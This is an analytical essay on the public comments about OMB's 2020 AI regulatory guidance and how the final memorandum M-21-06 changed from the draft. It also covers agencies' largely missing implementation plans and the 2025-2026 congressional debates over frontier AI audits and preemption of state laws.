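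The American Bankers Association wanted stricter oversight of its members' rivals. Online lenders and other non-banks generally had to obey the same consumer laws as banks, but regulators did not regularly examine most of them. The group asked regulators to apply OMB's principles evenly to banks and non-banks. It also warned about "screen scraping", in which customers give a technology company their bank password to let it collect their financial data. The interests of banks and technology companies clearly diverged on oversight, though banks could still support light regulation of AI in general.

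Google and the Chamber both asked for a chance to comment on the plans that agencies had to send OMB for carrying out the guidance, and Google wanted the general public to be able to comment too. Google also suggested that agencies try citizen juries, in which ordinary people study an issue in depth, when they write rules on AI. The Chamber proposed workshops with industry and wanted every plan finished by the end of 2020. OMB did not issue the final memorandum until November 17, so the draft's 180-day deadline for the plans would have fallen in May 2021.

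## The critics' case and what OMB decided

Privacy and human rights groups also answered OMB's request, and mostly asked for binding rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, wanted OMB to prohibit secret profiling and "unitary scoring", rating a person with a single general-purpose score. EPIC (2020) also called for mandatory transparency in automated decisions about people and for the guidance to cover the government's own AI.

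Amnesty International (2020) asked for a right to a remedy for people affected by AI, human rights impact assessments, independent audits, and protections for gig workers and people whose jobs AI might automate. Parts of its filing were outside the scope of Vought's draft, which did not cover the government's use of AI. Amnesty took its main examples of discrimination from policing and criminal justice, and it wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

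Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic filed a joint comment with researchers from the Berkman Klein Center. According to the Cyberlaw Clinic (2020), the comment used economic and social context to show that regulation and innovation "are not mutually exclusive". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, wanted concrete actions from OMB, according to Herchenroeder's headline. A 2023 CDT filing gives more of its reasoning.

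### Whether existing law reaches the harm

Industry groups argued that laws on lending, housing and consumer protection already apply to software. Critics complained that victims often can't use those laws. CDT (2023) told the White House science office that people could not challenge AI systems' outcomes under existing civil rights and consumer protection law, and that regulators found those laws harder to enforce. Amnesty blamed a lack of transparency, noting that the systems are usually proprietary.

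Suppose a landlord's screening program marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. The Fair Housing Act forbids this, but a rejected applicant learns only that someone else got the apartment. She would need to see many other applicants' scores to notice the pattern. A prejudiced human landlord might reveal his bias in a remark, though many don't.

Amnesty's most useful example was a simulation by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which ran its own replica of a predictive policing program on Oakland crime data. The records showed more crime in areas with more Black residents, partly because of biased policing. The program therefore sent more officers there, the officers made more arrests, and those arrests entered the data as evidence of more crime. A law that relies on individual complaints would struggle to address this, because each arrest may look justified on its own. Private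 lending has a related problem. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its wrongful refusals don't show up in its data as mistakes.

Industry replied that regulators should first check what existing rules cover and clarify them where necessary. This is fairly convincing for banks, which examiners already inspect, but less so for the online lenders the American Bankers Association had complained about.

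Alex Engler sided with the critics in Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, published in December 2020. He wrote that the lack of updated rules and enforcement "makes it easy to skirt the law by using algorithms". He also said the housing department's new rule on disparate impact made it impossible for plaintiffs to prove an algorithm had discriminated against them. Engler named no company that had escaped liability for either reason, so his argument rests on his reading of the rules.

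An agency could test the claim by sending matched pairs of fictitious applications, differing only in race or sex, to landlords and employers that use screening software. If it found many violations but had received few complaints about those companies, the critics would be right that the law was not reaching these companies. The agency would also have to test landlords and employers that don't use such software, to see whether AI was making the problem worse.

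### Who has to justify what

Vought's draft required agencies to justify new rules, and Business Roundtable wanted more emphasis on this requirement. Amnesty instead placed the burden on the companies that build AI and the institutions that use it. It said they should check for bias and establish who is accountable before deployment, and should not use AI at all where it might harm human rights and there is "no effective means of accountability". Amnesty also thought some high-impact decisions might require restrictions on deep learning, a type of AI whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

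Engler accepted more of OMB's approach than Amnesty did. He liked its focus on risk and on particular sectors, and thought the ten principles were consistent with the advice of leading AI ethics experts. He objected that OMB had turned them into a checklist for agencies to complete before making any new rule. Yet he thought several agencies already had work to do, including the Food and Drug Administration on medical devices that change as they receive new data, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on hiring software.

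"Checklist" slightly overstates the requirement, since Vought told agencies only to consider the principles, including for non-regulatory measures. But OMB's regulatory review office could treat them as a checklist in practice. Engler expected many AI rules to need the office's review because they would raise new legal or policy issues, even if their economic effect was below the usual $100 million threshold. He doubted its small staff had enough expertise in AI.

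Industry answered that delay also does harm, as in Google's wind turbine example. Economists add that an agency can benefit from waiting because it may learn something. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, called this the "option value of information" in a later filing with the White House science office. It wanted agencies to regulate only demonstrated market failures, and only when the benefits exceed the costs.

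An example with invented numbers shows how option value works. A new system has a 30 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm a year, and a rule preventing all of it would cost $40 million a year. The expected harm is $30 million a year, so regulating at once costs more than it saves. If a year's trial reveals whether the system is harmful, the agency can regulate only if it is, and the expected cost in later years falls to $12 million a year (30 percent of $40 million). But if nobody measures the harm during the trial, the agency learns nothing and the expected cost stays at $30 million a year.

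So the case for waiting is also a case for making companies report what happens, which is close to the audits Amnesty wanted. The case for waiting is weaker when the harm is permanent. But Amnesty had little to say about the harm that human decision-makers already do. If a program is less biased than the loan officers it would replace, applicants face the officers' more biased decisions for as long as the program is being checked.

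Settling this question requires evidence on how often testing before deployment would have caught the harms that people discovered afterwards, how long such tests take, and whether anyone could compensate the victims. The answer probably differs by field. The law already requires a drug company to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but doesn't require similar proof from a new shopping site before it opens.

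### Voluntary standards without enforcement

Amnesty wanted the law to require independent audits of AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. It also wanted technology companies to be legally required to look for human rights harms across their global operations, and to be liable for harms linked to their algorithms. EPIC had already petitioned the Federal Trade Commission to write rules for AI in commerce. In 2023, CDT and a coalition of civil rights and consumer groups asked the White House to make its AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles, binding on the administration.

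The main reply from the industry side came from the American Action Forum, which argued that agencies can revise guidance faster than binding rules. Companies also worry about what auditors would see. When a 2026 draft bill proposed mandatory audits for developers of the most advanced AI, the industry group NetChoice said the audits could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Careless auditors are a reasonable worry, but banks have shown examiners confidential records for decades.

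A voluntary standard can have some legal force. If a company advertises that it follows one and doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the claim as deceptive. A company that makes no such promise avoids this risk, even though it may be the one that most needs oversight.

A better way to test whether enforcement reduces errors would be to follow the same companies before and after a voluntary standard becomes compulsory. Comparing companies that follow a standard with those that don't would not settle the question, because careful companies are more likely to sign up. If errors fell sharply among the holdouts once they had to comply, the improvement would be due to enforcement, but if they had already been as safe as the companies that signed up, the law would have added only paperwork. Amnesty offered no before-and-after comparison.

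### From the draft to the final memorandum

Vought issued the final memorandum, M-21-06, on November 17, 2020. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans* (2020) that the memorandum reaffirmed the administration's light-touch approach. Vought kept the names and order of the ten principles but changed much of the wording beneath them.

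| Passage | Draft memorandum | Final memorandum (M-21-06) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Excludes "general" AI and government use | Still focuses on narrow AI and excludes government use, but no longer mentions "general" AI |
| Precaution | Avoid impossibly high standards | Same, but adds that narrow, evidence-based rules could help US companies compete |
| State laws | Consider holding back where a uniform national standard is not "essential" | Same, still with no definition of "essential" |
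| Public participation | Agencies "should" give people ample opportunity | Agencies "must" do so |
| Training data | Data must be good enough for the intended use | No such sentence |
| Risk | Compare AI with the system it replaces | Adds that rules should "presumably" permit AI that lessens risk |
| Flexibility | Adapt to rapid changes in AI | Be "technology neutral" and avoid mandates that would harm innovation |
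| Discrimination | Consider discriminatory outcomes, including unintended ones | Adds uses of AI that violate anti-discrimination statutes |
| Disclosure | May include saying when AI is in use | Adds explanations for non-experts and technical experts, and a warning that people may exploit what companies disclose |
| Voluntary standards | Agencies "should" prefer them | Agencies "must" prefer them, and must avoid entrenching incumbents |
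| Other countries | Promote "consistent" approaches | Promote "compatible" approaches and avoid needless divergence from trading partners |
| Agency plans | Send them to OMB | Send them to OMB and post them online |

Vought did not explain these changes or name any commenter in the memorandum. Several of the changes match commenters' requests, but OMB could have reached the same wording on its own or after talking to other agencies.

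Industry groups got several things they wanted. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked for technology-neutral rules. The Chamber also wanted independent agencies to follow the guidance, and Vought addressed the final version to those agencies. His new distinction between explanations for non-experts and for technical experts closely resembles the Chamber's between understandability and interpretability. The warning about exploiting disclosures fits Business Roundtable's concern about bad actors.

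Other requests were less successful. Google and the Chamber had wanted to comment on agencies' plans, but Vought only required agencies to publish them. For the Chamber, he added an instruction to assess similar AI functions consistently across sectors, but no guidelines on which uses were high-risk. The bankers had asked for clearer rules, and Vought added a passage telling agencies to give industry a way to ask how they interpret existing ones. He kept his warning that AI could favor incumbents, despite the Chamber's objection, and added a second warning, about standards.

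The critics got much less. M-21-06 contains no right to a remedy, no ban on secret profiling, and no requirement for independent audits or human rights impact assessments. Vought did add that regulation may be needed to protect privacy and people's ability to make informed decisions. He also wrote that rules can increase trust by reducing accidents, and so help an industry grow, an argument close to the Cyberlaw Clinic's. He moved away from the critics on data quality, cutting both the sentence about training data and a passage telling agencies that poor data could change a system's risks and benefits.

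EPIC's request to cover government AI failed too, though Trump signed a separate order in 2020 with principles for agencies' own use of AI. Engler thought it was reasonable to deal with government use in a different document.

The new presumption in favor of AI that reduces risk may matter most. A hospital program might miss fewer heart attacks than doctors do overall, but miss more among women. Because the program reduces total risk, an agency applying the presumption would start by assuming that hospitals may use it. The agency could still object under the fairness principle, and the word "presumably" leaves it some room, but it would have to make the case against the program.

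### The missing agency plans

Agencies' plans were due on May 17, 2021, four months after Joe Biden became president. Engler had hoped that Biden's appointees might use them to develop "sensible and effective AI regulations". Most agencies seem not to have written a plan.

Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) searched public websites for the plans in October and November 2022. Their paper, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined 41 agencies and found that about 88 percent of those likely to be covered had failed to submit a plan, which leaves about five that had. The search could have missed a plan that an agency sent to OMB privately, but Vought had required agencies to post them.

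A response could also contain almost no information. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) states that the department "has no information in response" to the memorandum. That may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the department looked for AI uses and regulatory barriers and found none, or never looked. Lawrence and colleagues recommended that future instructions specify how to interpret non-responses, which agencies must comply, and what counts as AI. They also thought agencies lacked expertise, staff and committed leadership.

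Agencies later did better with an OMB memorandum about their own use of AI. In January 2025, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* counted 55 agencies that had published plans or written determinations under it. Of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, 19 met the deadline and the rest followed within weeks. By then agencies had chief AI officers, and they were describing their own software, which is easier than surveying an industry's software.

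The missing plans make it hard to know what M-21-06 achieved. Industry got little from its second chance to identify burdensome rules. Engler's fear that the memorandum would discourage regulation is hard to check because agencies don't publish the rules they decided not to propose. The episode is weak evidence about enforcement, since agencies largely ignored a binding instruction that carried no obvious penalty. Companies following a voluntary standard may behave differently because they at least have customers to worry about.

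### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the White House science office asked the public which existing federal rules unnecessarily hindered AI. The two sides' positions had shifted since 2020, when industry groups defended existing law as largely sufficient and critics complained about its gaps. Now EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* defended existing laws as "a necessary protection" for people affected by AI. The International Center for Law & Economics wanted Congress to preempt conflicting state laws on how companies design, develop and train AI models, and future AI regulations to expire unless renewed.

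By 2026 Congress was focusing on the most capable general-purpose models, a subject that Vought's draft had set aside as "more theoretical". A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, offered something to both sides. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported that the bill would preempt, for three years, state laws specifically regulating AI model development. The bill also contained the audits that NetChoice disliked, with penalties of $1 million per violation.

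Critics wanted the federal rules but opposed preempting state laws. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. They called AI companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward, but said they would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". They also wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress.

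Three bills before Congress in December 2026 come closer to this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to arrange evaluations of advanced AI, and that the government could block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, and none has passed.

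The MONITOR Act would go furthest in shifting the burden of justification, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. A White House body called the SI Force had also given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The new regulator would oversee only advanced AI, so financial regulators would probably still oversee a bank's loan-scoring program.
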